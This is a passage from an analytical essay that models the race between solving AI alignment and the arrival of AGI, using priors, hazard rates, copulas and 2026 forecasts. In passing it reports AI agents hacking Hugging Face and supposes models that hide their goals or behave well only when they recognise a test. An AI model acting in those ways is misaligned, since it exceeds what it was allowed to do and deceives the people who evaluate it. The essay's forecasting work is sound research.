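All the figures so far assume that both events will eventually happen. Sevilla and Erdil point out that every rule of succession makes this assumption. A forecaster can instead reserve some probability for a problem being impossible, and raise it as failures accumulate. In Davidson's calculation, a 20% probability in 1956 that AGI is impossible rises to 23% by 2020 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and to 29% with 1/100. Allowing for this possibility doesn't change the odds in the case where AGI does arrive, but allowing for the possibility that no alignment method could ever work lowers them. Reserving 10% for that in 2000 gives 11% by 2026 with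 a first-trial probability of 1/300, which reduces the probability that alignment is solved first from 52% to 46%. Under Laplace's rule, the 10% grows to 75% because the rule gives early success a high probability and none occurred. The probability that alignment is solved first then falls from 66% to 16%, which is one more reason to distrust the 66%.

### Odds within a stated horizon

The race probability covers every possible AGI arrival date, including dates thousands of years away. The table shows the chance that alignment is solved first, given that AGI arrives within a certain time.

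| AGI arrives within | Laplace's rule | 1/300 for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14% | 1.5% |
| 50 years | 38% | 6.7% |
| 100 years | 48% | 12% |
| 300 years | 58% | 24% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 39% |
| Any length of time | 66% | 52% |

The probabilities in the top row are low because ten years is a short time to solve a problem that has gone unsolved for 26. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of solving alignment in the next ten years is 10/37, or 27%. If AGI arrives within those ten years, it arrives about halfway through them on average, so the chance that alignment is solved first is only about half of that. At 1/300, the ten-year chance is 10/335, or 3%, and half of that is 1.5%.

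The gap between the top and bottom rows comes more from the timing of AGI than from uncertainty about the hazard rates. An early arrival leaves less time for alignment research, whatever the rates. With known rates of 2% for alignment and 3% for AGI, the race probability is 40%, but it drops to 9% if AGI arrives within ten years.

At 1/300, most of the 52% headline figure comes from the very distant future. Scenarios in which AGI arrives within a century and alignment comes first contribute only 2.5 percentage points. Even with a limit of 10,000 years, the chance that alignment comes first is only 50%. Under Laplace's rule, the first century contributes 28 of the 66 percentage points, so more than half still comes from later dates.

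The race itself may end sooner than that, because it is over as soon as either event happens. The median time until then is 17 years under Laplace's rule and 143 years at 1/300. For the next ten years, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome after ten years | Laplace's rule | 1/300 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment has come first | 25% | 2.9% |
| AGI has come first | 11% | 2.6% |
| Neither has happened | 64% | 94.5% |

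The 25% for Laplace's rule is consistent with the 14% in the earlier table because, in nearly all of the histories that make up the 25%, alignment is solved within ten years and AGI arrives after those ten years. In the histories where AGI also arrives within ten years, it usually arrives before alignment is solved.

Two forecasters could therefore agree on every input and still report 66% and 14%. Someone deciding how to prepare for AGI in the next decade needs the 14% figure, and the 66% figure could badly mislead them. An estimate of the race probability is only useful if readers know which AGI dates it covers.

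A shorter horizon also makes the estimate more reliable. At 1/300, Davidson's curve gives a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years from the start of research and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. Nobody knows whether AI researchers will exist that far ahead or what they will be working on. Sevilla and Erdil say their version of Laplace's rule is unsuitable for forecasting a period much longer than the record behind it. Alignment's record is 26 years long, so it gives some basis for forecasting the next decade or two but a very poor one for the next thousand years.

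If AGI arrives soon, the chance that alignment was solved first depends almost entirely on how quickly researchers can solve alignment, and the AGI prior has little effect. For example, suppose alignment keeps its Laplace scale of 27 years and AGI's scale rises from 71 to 369 years. The overall probability that alignment is solved first rises from 66% to 86%, but the probability given AGI within ten years rises only from 14% to 15%.

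## Replacing the AGI prior with current forecasts

The two AGI priors used so far have median waits of 71 and 369 years. They give AGI a 12% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of arriving within ten years, and neither estimate is based on what AI systems can now do.

### What the years of failure leave out

An elapsed-time prior gives every year without AGI the same weight, whether it is 1974 or 2026. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for such a result was about 2054. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later.

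Software shows the same pattern. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the best systems could often finish programming tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and that the length of task they could manage had been doubling every four months since 2024. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends".

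None of this proves that AGI is close. Wiblin points out that AI is still poor at messy work such as running a café, and that nobody knows how far training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on other tasks. Some abilities that AGI needs may be mostly missing from current systems. But these arguments are about what AI can and cannot do, which an estimate based only on the number of years since 1956 leaves out.

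A forecaster can still use the prior as a starting point. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the odds that AGI arrives within ten years are 10 to 369. Suppose the achievements of the past few years are 20 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. The odds then become 200 to 369, a probability of 35%. In a review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI similarly uses models to help form a prior and treats people's own predictions as the updated view.

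### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Three months of fast progress in coding brought both dates forward by about a year and a half. Under an elapsed-time prior, three months without success would have moved both dates six months later, because the median remaining wait would also have grown by three months.

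For its August update, the AI Futures Project extrapolated three trends: how much AI speeds up programmers, how much the leading AI company earns, and how long a coding task AI can complete. All three gave similar dates for an automated coder. The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the combined model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. According to comments on the project's post, Kokotajlo's median for the later milestone of top-expert-dominating AI is November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

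Ryan Greenblatt forecasts a different milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will reach it by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

A much larger panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who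 have unusually good forecasting records, gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

Metaculus has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI and for a "general" one. The second is much more demanding and includes a robotics test, which AGI as defined here would not have to pass.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland, April) | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
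| AI Futures Project (Halstead, August) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2026) | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, August) | Top-expert-dominating AI | Median November 2028 |
| Metaculus (2026) | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027, middle half from September 2026 to November 2029 |
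| Metaculus (2026) | General AI | Median November 2030, middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts (April–May) | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

The Metaculus figure for general AI may have moved during the year. In early September, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog gave Metaculus's AGI median as February 2033, but may have been citing a different question.

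No row matches the definition of AGI used here exactly, and an automated coder could arrive well before AGI. The panel's definition is the closest, but its forecast predates the mathematical results of September, and the panel has been too cautious before. Its experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability, but a model reached the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

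Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete that already looked too low by early March. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the past 18 months of progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the earlier AGI dates more weight than the panel does, but a limited one, because the misses were mostly on benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and AGI may depend more on the kind of messy work that produces those effects.

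### Averaging over the forecast dates

With a forecast in place of the AGI prior, the race probability is still the average height of the solution curve over the dates on which AGI might arrive. In symbols,

race probability = ∫ F_S(t) f_A(t) dt,

where f_A(t) is now the forecast's probability per year that AGI arrives t years from now. The forecast can have any shape. Suppose that someone thinks AGI is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 15 years. With alignment's Laplace scale of 27, the chances that alignment has been solved by those dates are 2/29, 5/32 and 15/42, or 7%, 16% and 36%. Their average is 19%. With a scale of 325, the same calculation gives 2%.

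A smooth forecast needs an integral. The simplest choice is an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate. If its median is five years, AGI has about a 13% chance of arriving in each year that it has not arrived before. The race probability is then

1 − x eˣ E₁(x), with x = c_S ln 2 / 5,

where E₁ is a standard function called the exponential integral. For c_S = 27, x is 3.74 and the race probability is 18%. For c_S = 325, x is 45 and the race probability is 2%. The same numbers come from adding three lines to the earlier simulation:

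```python
agi = rng.exponential(5 / np.log(2), 1_000_000)
for c in (27, 325):
    print((agi / (c + agi)).mean())   # about 0.18, then 0.02
```

The independent priors gave 66% and 52%. Using an AGI forecast with a five-year median instead cuts the first figure by almost three quarters and brings the second close to zero. The table repeats the calculation for other medians and other first-trial probabilities for alignment, still counting alignment's failures from 2000.

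| Median wait for AGI | 1/2 (c_S = 27) | 1/100 (c_S = 125) | 1/300 (c_S = 325) | 1/1000 (c_S = 1,025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 5 years | 18% | 5.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 years | 29% | 9.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 30 years | 50% | 22% | 11% | 3.9% |

Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI belongs near the top row. The Metaculus median for general AI is slightly under four years away, but its upper quartile is almost ten years away, as in the five-year row. The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts belong in the bottom row. Multiplying their 80% by the conditional forecasts gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An exponential distribution with a 30-year median comes within six percentage points of each.

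### A shortcut for short deadlines

When t is small compared with c_S, the solution curve t/(c_S + t) is almost the straight line t/c_S. Its average over the AGI dates is then the mean wait for AGI divided by c_S. Since 1/c_S is very nearly alignment's current hazard rate,

race probability ≈ mean years until AGI × alignment's current hazard rate.

The mean of an exponential distribution with a five-year median is 7.2 years. With c_S = 325, the shortcut gives 7.2/325, or 2.2%, and the exact figure is 2.1%. With c_S = 27, it gives 27%, well above the exact 18%, because many of the AGI dates are late enough for the solution curve to have flattened. The shortcut always overestimates the probability, so it gives an upper limit.

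AGI's first-trial probability no longer enters the calculation, and the most important part of the alignment prior is its own first-trial probability. Raising that from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the race probability by more than seven when AGI's median is five years. The start date matters much less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2014 instead of 2000 raises the race probability only from 2.1% to 2.2%. Under Laplace's rule the same change raises it from 18% to 30%, but this again reflects the defect of a 50% first-trial probability.

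The shortcut also shows why a median alone doesn't adequately describe an AGI forecast. Two forecasts can have the same five-year median but very different means, because late dates raise the mean without moving the median. Wiblin gives a reason to expect some late dates. Progress may slow if AGI has not arrived by 2030, because the AI industry will by then be using such a large share of the world's computer chips that it can no longer grow by taking them from other products.

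In the extreme case, a forecast gives some chance that AGI never arrives. If that chance is 10%, and alignment is certain to be solved eventually, the race probability at 1/300 rises from 2% to 12%. All of the increase comes from cases where AGI never arrives, so a forecaster who wants to know whether alignment will be ready for AGI should exclude them.

### Apart Research's calculation

The mixed method has a published precedent from 2022 by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Apart described a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for alignment. Very few had thought about when alignment would be solved, and those who gave an answer expected it within 15 years, by 2037. Based on these answers, Apart modelled the solution date as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years.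 It then drew random pairs of dates, one from this distribution and one from a Metaculus forecast for AGI, and alignment came first in 58.7% of the pairs. Apart described the normal distribution as an illustration and said it might be optimistic.

Apart's printed formula refers to the Metaculus forecast for "weak AGI", but its 58.7% result doesn't seem to fit that forecast. If AGI were certain to arrive on a single known date, the normal curve would give 58.7% only for a date in 2039. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the median for weak AGI at January 2026 as of July 2023. With that median, AGI arrives by January 2026 in half the cases, and the normal curve gives alignment at most a 14% chance of having been solved by then. Even if alignment came first in all the other cases, the total probability of it coming first could not exceed 57%.

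The weak-AGI median was probably somewhat later when Apart did the calculation, so 58.7% is possible. But unless the median was close to 2040, that figure would require a large share of the AGI dates to lie very far in the future. Apart most likely used the forecast for the stronger milestone. A forecast from the same period that puts AGI later gives a higher number. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record, reported that its previous estimate had been a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. If the probability is spread evenly within each of those periods, Apart's curve for alignment gives about 78%.

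The normal curve also wrongly places about 7% of its probability before 2022, so in one draw out of fifteen, alignment was solved before Apart wrote the post. Alignment came before AGI in all of those draws, and removing them lowers the probability that alignment comes first from 58.7% to about 56%.

To update the calculation, we also remove the part of the curve between 2022 and the end of 2026 and use an exponential AGI forecast with a five-year median. This gives a race probability of 27%. That is higher than the 18% from Laplace's rule because the normal curve makes a solution more likely each year as 2037 approaches, while an elapsed-time prior makes it less likely. The higher figure relies on guesses from the few people in London who were willing to make one, and Apart gave no further evidence for 2037. But the method was consistent in using people's judgment for both problems.

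### Evidence on only one side

The mixed method, as applied above, treats AGI and alignment differently. The AGI forecast reflects benchmarks, revenue and the experience of thousands of programmers, while the alignment prior reflects only a guess about difficulty and 26 years of failure. This difference has a large effect on the result.

The odds that alignment has been solved within t years are t to c_S, so evidence that multiplies those odds by five at every date divides c_S by five. The Metaculus median for general AI is about four years away, so the evidence has in effect reduced AGI's scale from 369 to about 4, a factor of nearly 100. If equally strong evidence reduced alignment's scale by the same factor, the ratio of the scales would not change, and the race probability would return to 52%. The mixed method gives low figures because it updates the AGI forecast but not the alignment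 forecast.

Justifying the 52% estimate would require evidence that alignment has come as far as AGI has. The next table shows how weaker evidence would change the estimate, starting from c_S = 325 and keeping the five-year exponential forecast for AGI.

| Evidence multiplies alignment's odds by | Chance that alignment is solved within ten years | Race probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
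| 1 (no evidence) | 3% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 38% | 26% |

Several kinds of result could justify a factor above 1:

- A method might keep working, without redesign, on model after model as they become more capable.
- A theory might correctly predict which ways of training will give an AI unintended goals, before anyone has tried them.
- Researchers might repeatedly find flaws that another team had hidden in a model. One competition that Apart listed in 2022 was a small version of this, in which entrants had to detect neural networks that someone had secretly tampered with.
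- Independent experts might agree that researchers have finished several items on a list of subproblems written years earlier.

To turn such a result into a factor, a forecaster has to compare how likely it would be if alignment were within ten years of a solution with how likely it would be if it were not. Suppose researchers would pass a demanding test with hidden flaws half the time in the first case and a tenth of the time in the second. Passing would then multiply the ten-year odds by five, and failing would multiply them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

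Evidence can also lower the odds. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which suggests that a leading developer still could not make its systems reliably do what it intended. The more surprising this was, the more it should change the forecast. Someone who expected such failures to continue until shortly before alignment is solved should hardly change their estimate.

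The case for updating the alignment prior as well as the AGI prior is that both should reflect relevant evidence. Researchers now run experiments on capable AI systems, and the results must be some evidence of how hard alignment is. Leaving the alignment prior unchanged assumes that those results cancel out exactly.

The case against is that nobody knows how to interpret them. Forecasters can check a prediction about coding benchmarks within months and learn from their mistakes, as Todd did, but alignment has no comparable measure. Good behaviour in a weaker system might not carry over to AGI, and a more capable system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Apart complained in 2022 that there were too few AI safety benchmarks, and the ones it listed covered narrow subproblems.

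A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. The first-trial probability is supposed to describe how hard alignment looked in 2000, but a forecaster who chooses it in 2026 knows what has happened since. They might choose 1/1000 because of recent failures, then lower the odds again because of the same failures. Writing down the reasons for the first-trial probability makes this mistake easier to catch.

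On balance, it is better to update alignment's prior too, using small factors and giving a reason for each. If the median forecast for AGI is five years away, factors between 1/5 and 5 give a 0.4% to 9% probability that alignment is solved first. Even odds would require a factor of more than 70, which implies about a 70% chance that alignment is solved within ten years.

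## Allowing for causes that affect both processes

The calculations above treat the dates of solving alignment and reaching AGI as independent, although the same discoveries, people and money affect both. Medical statisticians face a similar problem with causes of death. *For causal analysis of competing risks*, an article from the statistics training company Statistical Horizons, gives the example of heart disease and cancer. If the two diseases share risk factors, a death from heart disease is evidence that the person was also at higher risk of cancer.

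### Why two separate forecasts are not enough

Suppose researchers are equally likely to solve alignment in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2031, 2041 or 2051. The probability that alignment is solved first still depends on how the two dates are correlated.

| How the dates pair up | AGI date if alignment comes in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 | Alignment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
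| Matched (early with early) | 2031 | 2041 | 2051 | 100% |
| Independent | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | 67% |
| Opposed (early with late) | 2051 | 2041 | 2031 | 67% |
| Shifted | 2051 | 2031 | 2041 | 33% |

Every row uses the same two forecasts. Statisticians call the link between the two dates a copula. To describe one, they replace each date with its rank in its own forecast, such as "earliest third", and specify how often each pair of ranks occurs together. Abe Sklar's 1959 theorem shows that any joint forecast of two dates consists of the two separate forecasts plus a copula. A forecaster can therefore change the copula without changing the forecast for either date.

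In *Assessing how the dependence structure affects the reliability parameter*, Barbiero (2017) used copulas to study stress-strength reliability, the engineering version of the race probability. Engineers usually assume that stress and strength are independent, and Barbiero warns that this can make the reliability estimate too high or too low.

The same applies to the curves from Laplace's rule, with scales of 27 years for alignment and 71 for AGI. If the two dates are independent, the race probability is 66%. If they are perfectly correlated, both always fall at the same percentile of their forecasts. The wait for alignment is then 27/71 of the wait for AGI, so alignment always comes first. If they are perfectly negatively correlated, an alignment date at percentile u goes with an AGI date at percentile 1 − u. Alignment then comes first when 27u/(1 − u) is less than 71(1 − u)/u, which is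 true for u below 0.62, so the race probability is 62%.

### A shared pace

Perfect matching is unrealistic. A weaker link arises when an unknown factor speeds up or slows down both kinds of research. *General Semiparametric Shared Frailty Model Estimation and Simulation with frailtySurv* (2017), a paper on statistical software, describes the same situation with hard drives. Commercial models may last longer than consumer models because their makers use better materials. If a buyer doesn't know which kind they have, an early first failure suggests that their other drives will fail early too.

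Statisticians call such a hidden factor a shared frailty. It multiplies the hazard rate of every member of a group, and for anyone who knew its value the lifetimes would be independent. For alignment and AGI, we can call it the pace, w, so that a pace of 2 doubles both hazard rates. The race probability follows in four steps:

1. Give w an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that its density is e^(−w), and let alignment's hazard rate be w/27 per year.
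2. For a known w, the chance that alignment is still unsolved after t years is e^(−wt/27). Averaging over w gives ∫ e^(−w) e^(−wt/27) dw = 27/(27 + t), which is the survival curve from Laplace's rule.
3. Let AGI's hazard rate be w/71. The same averaging gives 71/(71 + t), so both separate forecasts stay as they were.
4. For a known w, the formula for two known rates gives (w/27)/(w/27 + w/71) = 71/98. The pace cancels, so the answer is 72% whatever the pace turns out to be.

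In general,

race probability with a shared pace = c_A/(c_A + c_S).

The independent calculation uses the same hazard rates but gives each process its own pace. This makes the slower process more likely to finish first, because its pace might be high while the other's is low. A single shared pace removes this possibility, so it favours the process that was already more likely to finish first. If the scales are equal, the race probability stays at 50%.

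Four more lines in the earlier simulation confirm the result:

```python
w = rng.exponential(1, 1_000_000)
align = rng.exponential(27 / w)
agi   = rng.exponential(71 / w)
print((align < agi).mean())   # about 0.72
```

Barbiero found the same pattern with a different copula. When one process had three times the hazard rate of the other, it had a 75% chance of coming first if the two were independent. That chance ranged from 72% with the strongest negative link the copula allowed to 84% with the strongest positive one. When the rates were equal, the chance was 50% regardless of the link.

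The link is stronger when the pace is more uncertain. *A bivariate cure copula model with zero-inflated gamma frailty for right-censored data* (2026) shows that a shared gamma-distributed frailty, of which the exponential is a special case, produces a Clayton copula whose strength equals the frailty's variance. The variance here is 1. Raising it to 2, while keeping the two separate curves fixed, increases the race probability from 72% to 79%.

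The link has a larger effect on forecasts for the near future:

| Link between the dates | Any AGI date | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly opposed | 62% | 0% |
| Independent | 66% | 14% |
| Shared pace | 72% | 25% |
| Perfectly matched | 100% | 100% |

Under Laplace's rule, AGI has only a 12% chance of arriving within ten years. If it does arrive that soon, research is probably moving fast in general, so alignment research has probably been fast too. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for both problems, assuming a shared pace raises the overall probability that alignment is solved first only from 52% to 53%. If AGI arrives within ten years, the same assumption nearly doubles that probability, from 1.5% to 2.9%.

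### The lowest and highest possible values

We can also find the full range of race probabilities that these two curves allow. After 44 years, there is a 62% chance that alignment has been solved and a 38% chance that AGI has arrived. Even if every history with AGI by then also contains an alignment solution, another 24% of histories contain a solution but no AGI. Alignment came first in those, so the race probability is at least 24%.

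The same argument works at any date t and gives a minimum race probability of F_S(t) − F_A(t), where F_A(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by then. This gap is widest at t = √(27 × 71), or about 44 years. The maximum race probability is 1 minus the largest value of F_A(t) − F_S(t). Here it is 100%, because at every date alignment is more likely to have been solved than AGI is to have arrived.

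These limits are called the Makarov bounds. G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf derived them independently in 1982, answering Andrey Kolmogorov's question about what the separate distributions of two variables imply about the distribution of their sum. In *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Zhang and Richardson (2024) extend the answer to differences, which applies here because the sign of the difference between the two arrival times determines whether alignment or AGI comes first. They also correct earlier papers on whether a joint forecast can reach the limits or only approach them, and in this case it can reach both.

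For a link to reach 24%, alignment would have to be solved no earlier than AGI, but still within 44 years, whenever AGI arrived within those 44 years. No plausible cause would impose such a cutoff, so the true figure is very unlikely to be near 24%. In one link that reaches it, a solution after eight years means that AGI is more than two centuries away, while a solution after nine years means that AGI arrived in the first year. But the rank correlation between the two dates in this example is only about −0.1, so a forecaster who knew only that the dates were almost uncorrelated could not rule this link out.

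### The same links with AGI five years away

The five-year AGI forecast used earlier had a known, constant hazard rate, so there was no uncertainty about AGI's pace that could be correlated with alignment's pace. To study that correlation, we can use a curve of the same form as before with c_A = 5. Its median is also five years, but it gives a 10% chance that AGI takes more than 45 years. With c_S = 27 and the two processes still independent, these late dates raise the probability that alignment is solved first from 18% to 24%.

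| Link between the dates | c_S = 27, any AGI date | c_S = 27, AGI within ten years | c_S = 325, any AGI date | c_S = 325, AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly opposed | 30% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Independent | 24% | 10% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Shared pace | 16% | 11% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Perfectly matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AGI is now more likely to arrive first, so a shared pace lowers the probability that alignment is solved before AGI from 24% to 5/32, or about 16%. The Makarov bounds on this probability are 0% and 60% when c_S is 27, and 0% and 22% when c_S is 325.

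Assuming that the two processes are independent gives a different answer from assuming that they share a pace, but almost all of the difference comes from scenarios where AGI takes more than ten years. If AGI arrives within ten years, the answers are nearly the same, because its arrival is no longer surprising and reveals little about the pace. The first-trial probability for alignment matters far more than the choice between these assumptions, since lowering it from 1/2 to 1/300 cuts the ten-year figure from about 10% to 1%.

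### Why data cannot reveal the link

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that even a large collection of similar races would not show how such dates are linked. He considered an experiment on animals exposed to several possible causes of death. Each animal dies only once, so the experimenter learns when it died and from what cause, but not when the other causes would have killed it. For any set of results, even perfect results from an unlimited number of animals, some set of independent causes would produce exactly the same data.

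Tsiatis showed that a good fit to the data does not support the assumption of independence, because some independent model always fits. Researchers had sometimes treated a good fit as support. Wrongly assuming independence can cause large errors. In Tsiatis's invented example of two linked diseases, an animal exposed only to the first would have a 37% chance of surviving to age 10 (in arbitrary units), but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 0.25% from the same data on deaths.

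Suppose an observer could watch thousands of civilisations try to solve alignment and build AGI, with each attempt ending at the first success. If alignment came first in 72% of attempts, regardless of when they ended, and half of all attempts ended within 19.6 years, a shared pace with median waits of 27 years for alignment and 71 for AGI would explain the results perfectly. Independent dates with medians of 31 and 223 years would explain them equally well, so the observer could not tell which AGI median was correct.

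Knowing the separate curves may not reveal the link either, as Martin Crowder proved in 1991. He called this an "identifiability crisis", as *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2013) recounts. The paper shows that the data can identify the copula, which describes the link, if it belongs to certain restricted families, but somebody has to justify choosing the family. Another approach is to find something that affects only one of the two risks, as *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) does. A computer chip shortage that delayed AGI but didn't affect alignment theory might work, if there were many races to compare.

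The race between alignment and AGI happens only once. Unlike in the animal experiment, we might observe both dates, because the second event may still happen after the first. People might solve alignment after AGI arrives, or build AGI long after solving alignment. But one pair of dates is far too little to establish a link between the two processes, so the case for any particular link has to come from arguments about causes.

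### What could link the two dates

The most general shared cause is that solving alignment and building AGI may both depend on understanding intelligence. If it is hard to explain how a learning system acquires its abilities and goals, both will probably happen late. This would make the two dates positively correlated, much as a shared pace of progress would.

The forum post *Understanding how hard alignment is* measures the difficulty of alignment with a ratio. It divides the years needed to build aligned AGI, in a world that waits until it is more than 95% confident of safety, by the years needed to build AGI in the world as it is. To compare arrival times, we could similarly divide the years until alignment is solved by the years until AGI. Alignment comes first if this ratio is below 1, however fast both fields are moving. The post argues that estimates of alignment's difficulty differ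 widely and that people cannot reliably express much of the uncertainty as probabilities.

If the pace is shared, news about AI progress should also change the alignment forecast. Shortening AGI's scale from 369 years to 5 raises its estimated hazard rate about 74-fold. Suppose a factor of five comes from a faster pace in both fields and the rest is specific to AGI. Alignment's scale then falls from 325 years to 65, and the race probability with a shared pace rises from 1.5% to 7%. One objection is that much recent progress has been on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Alignment has few such tasks, so it may share little of the speedup.

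Intelligence might also have a simple core that someone could discover suddenly. AGI would then come early, and the jump in ability could break alignment methods that had worked on weaker systems. In that case, early AGI would go with late alignment. This negative link might barely change the overall race probability, or even raise it, but if AGI arrives soon, it would make alignment much less likely to come first, as the 0% figures for perfectly opposed dates show.

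Money and talent can make the dates of AGI and solved alignment move together or in opposite directions. They may move together because a boom in AI investment pays for both kinds of research, or because alarming progress in AI draws more people into alignment. AI tools that speed up all research also have this effect, as do decisions to slow AI down while alignment lags. But a researcher who leaves one field for the other slows the first and speeds up the second.

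Moving researchers from alignment to other AI research affects the two fields very unequally because they differ so much in size. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, the world had about 300 alignment researchers and about 300 times as many other AI researchers. If 30 alignment researchers had switched, alignment would have lost a tenth of its workforce, while the rest of AI research would have grown by about 0.03%. If hazard rates are proportional to the number of researchers, this switch raises alignment's Laplace scale from 27 to 30 years and lowers the independent race probability from 66% to 64%. Nearly all of that drop comes from slower alignment research rather than earlier AGI.

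Some alignment work also makes AI more capable. For example, alignment researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which helped make chatbots commercially useful. Such spillovers are a positive link, because progress on alignment brings AGI closer.

A spillover from alignment work to AGI affects the race only if it occurs before alignment is solved. If only a complete solution to alignment would speed up AGI, the race probability doesn't change, because alignment has already come first. Suppose instead that partial progress also speeds up AGI, and that alignment has a hazard rate of 2% a year and AGI 3%, so the race probability is 40%. New funding that raised alignment's rate to 3% would increase the race probability to 50% if AGI's rate stayed the same. If the same work also raised AGI's rate to 3.5%, the race probability would be 46%, and the gain would disappear only if AGI's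 rate reached 4.5%. Alignment work therefore improves the odds as long as it speeds up alignment by a larger proportion than it speeds up AGI, though it may still bring AGI forward.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that the connection between alignment and capabilities research weakens as alignment gets harder. If alignment is easy, the ordinary work of making a product do what customers want may solve much of it, but if it is hard, for instance because an AI might hide its real goals, the necessary research may do little to improve products. Spillovers would then link the date alignment is solved to the date AGI arrives most strongly when alignment is easy.

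A single discovery could also settle both problems at once. In the standard model for this, which Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967, one random shock ends the first process, another ends the second, and a third ends both together. *Dependent censoring with simultaneous death times based on the Generalized Marshall-Olkin model* (Escobar-Bach and Helali, 2023) illustrates it with married couples. Spouses usually die at different times, but a catastrophe can kill both on the same day.

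If the total hazard rates stay at 2% a year for alignment and 3% for AGI, but each includes a shared rate of 1% for a discovery that would settle both, then the rate is 1% for alignment alone and 2% for AGI alone. The three rates add up to 4% a year, so alignment comes first with probability 25%, AGI comes first with probability 50%, and they tie with probability 25%. The race probability is 25% if ties count as failures and 50% if they count as successes, compared with 40% under independence.

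If one discovery supplied both AGI and a way to align it at the same moment, alignment would not strictly have come first. But the method would be ready when AGI started running, which is the reason for wanting alignment first. In most cases engineers would need time to turn the discovery into a working AGI, so the alignment method would exist before it. The exception is a method that people can find only by running the AGI. A forecaster who expects ties to be common should give their probability separately.

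In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes something close to a shared discovery. He imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. With it, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He uses the example to show that alignment is possible in principle, but he is very pessimistic about solving it in time. Without the textbook, researchers might well learn how to build AGI long before they learn how to align it.

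The last cause is that some alignment methods may need testing on systems close to AGI. If so, nobody could solve alignment until such systems existed, and a late AGI would mean a late solution. This creates a strong positive link between the two dates, but it lowers the odds of solving alignment first even when AGI is decades away, because extra years before the first suitable system would not help.

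Suppose the first suitable system appears two years before AGI. With a Laplace scale of 27 years, the chance of solving alignment in those two years is 2/29, or 7%, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2090. The chance rises to 16% if the gap is five years and 27% if it is ten. The 7% is lower than the 24% minimum calculated above because the need for testing rules out early solutions, which changes the forecast for alignment itself as well as its link to AGI's arrival.

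Discounting the failures from before the testing period makes little difference if the first-trial probability is 1/300. Ignoring all 26 years of them raises the chance of success in a two-year period only from 0.6% to 0.7%. The length of the testing period matters much more. If today's AI systems are already similar enough to AGI for the tests, the testing period has begun, and alignment researchers have all the time that remains before AGI.

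## Allowing for AI that speeds up research

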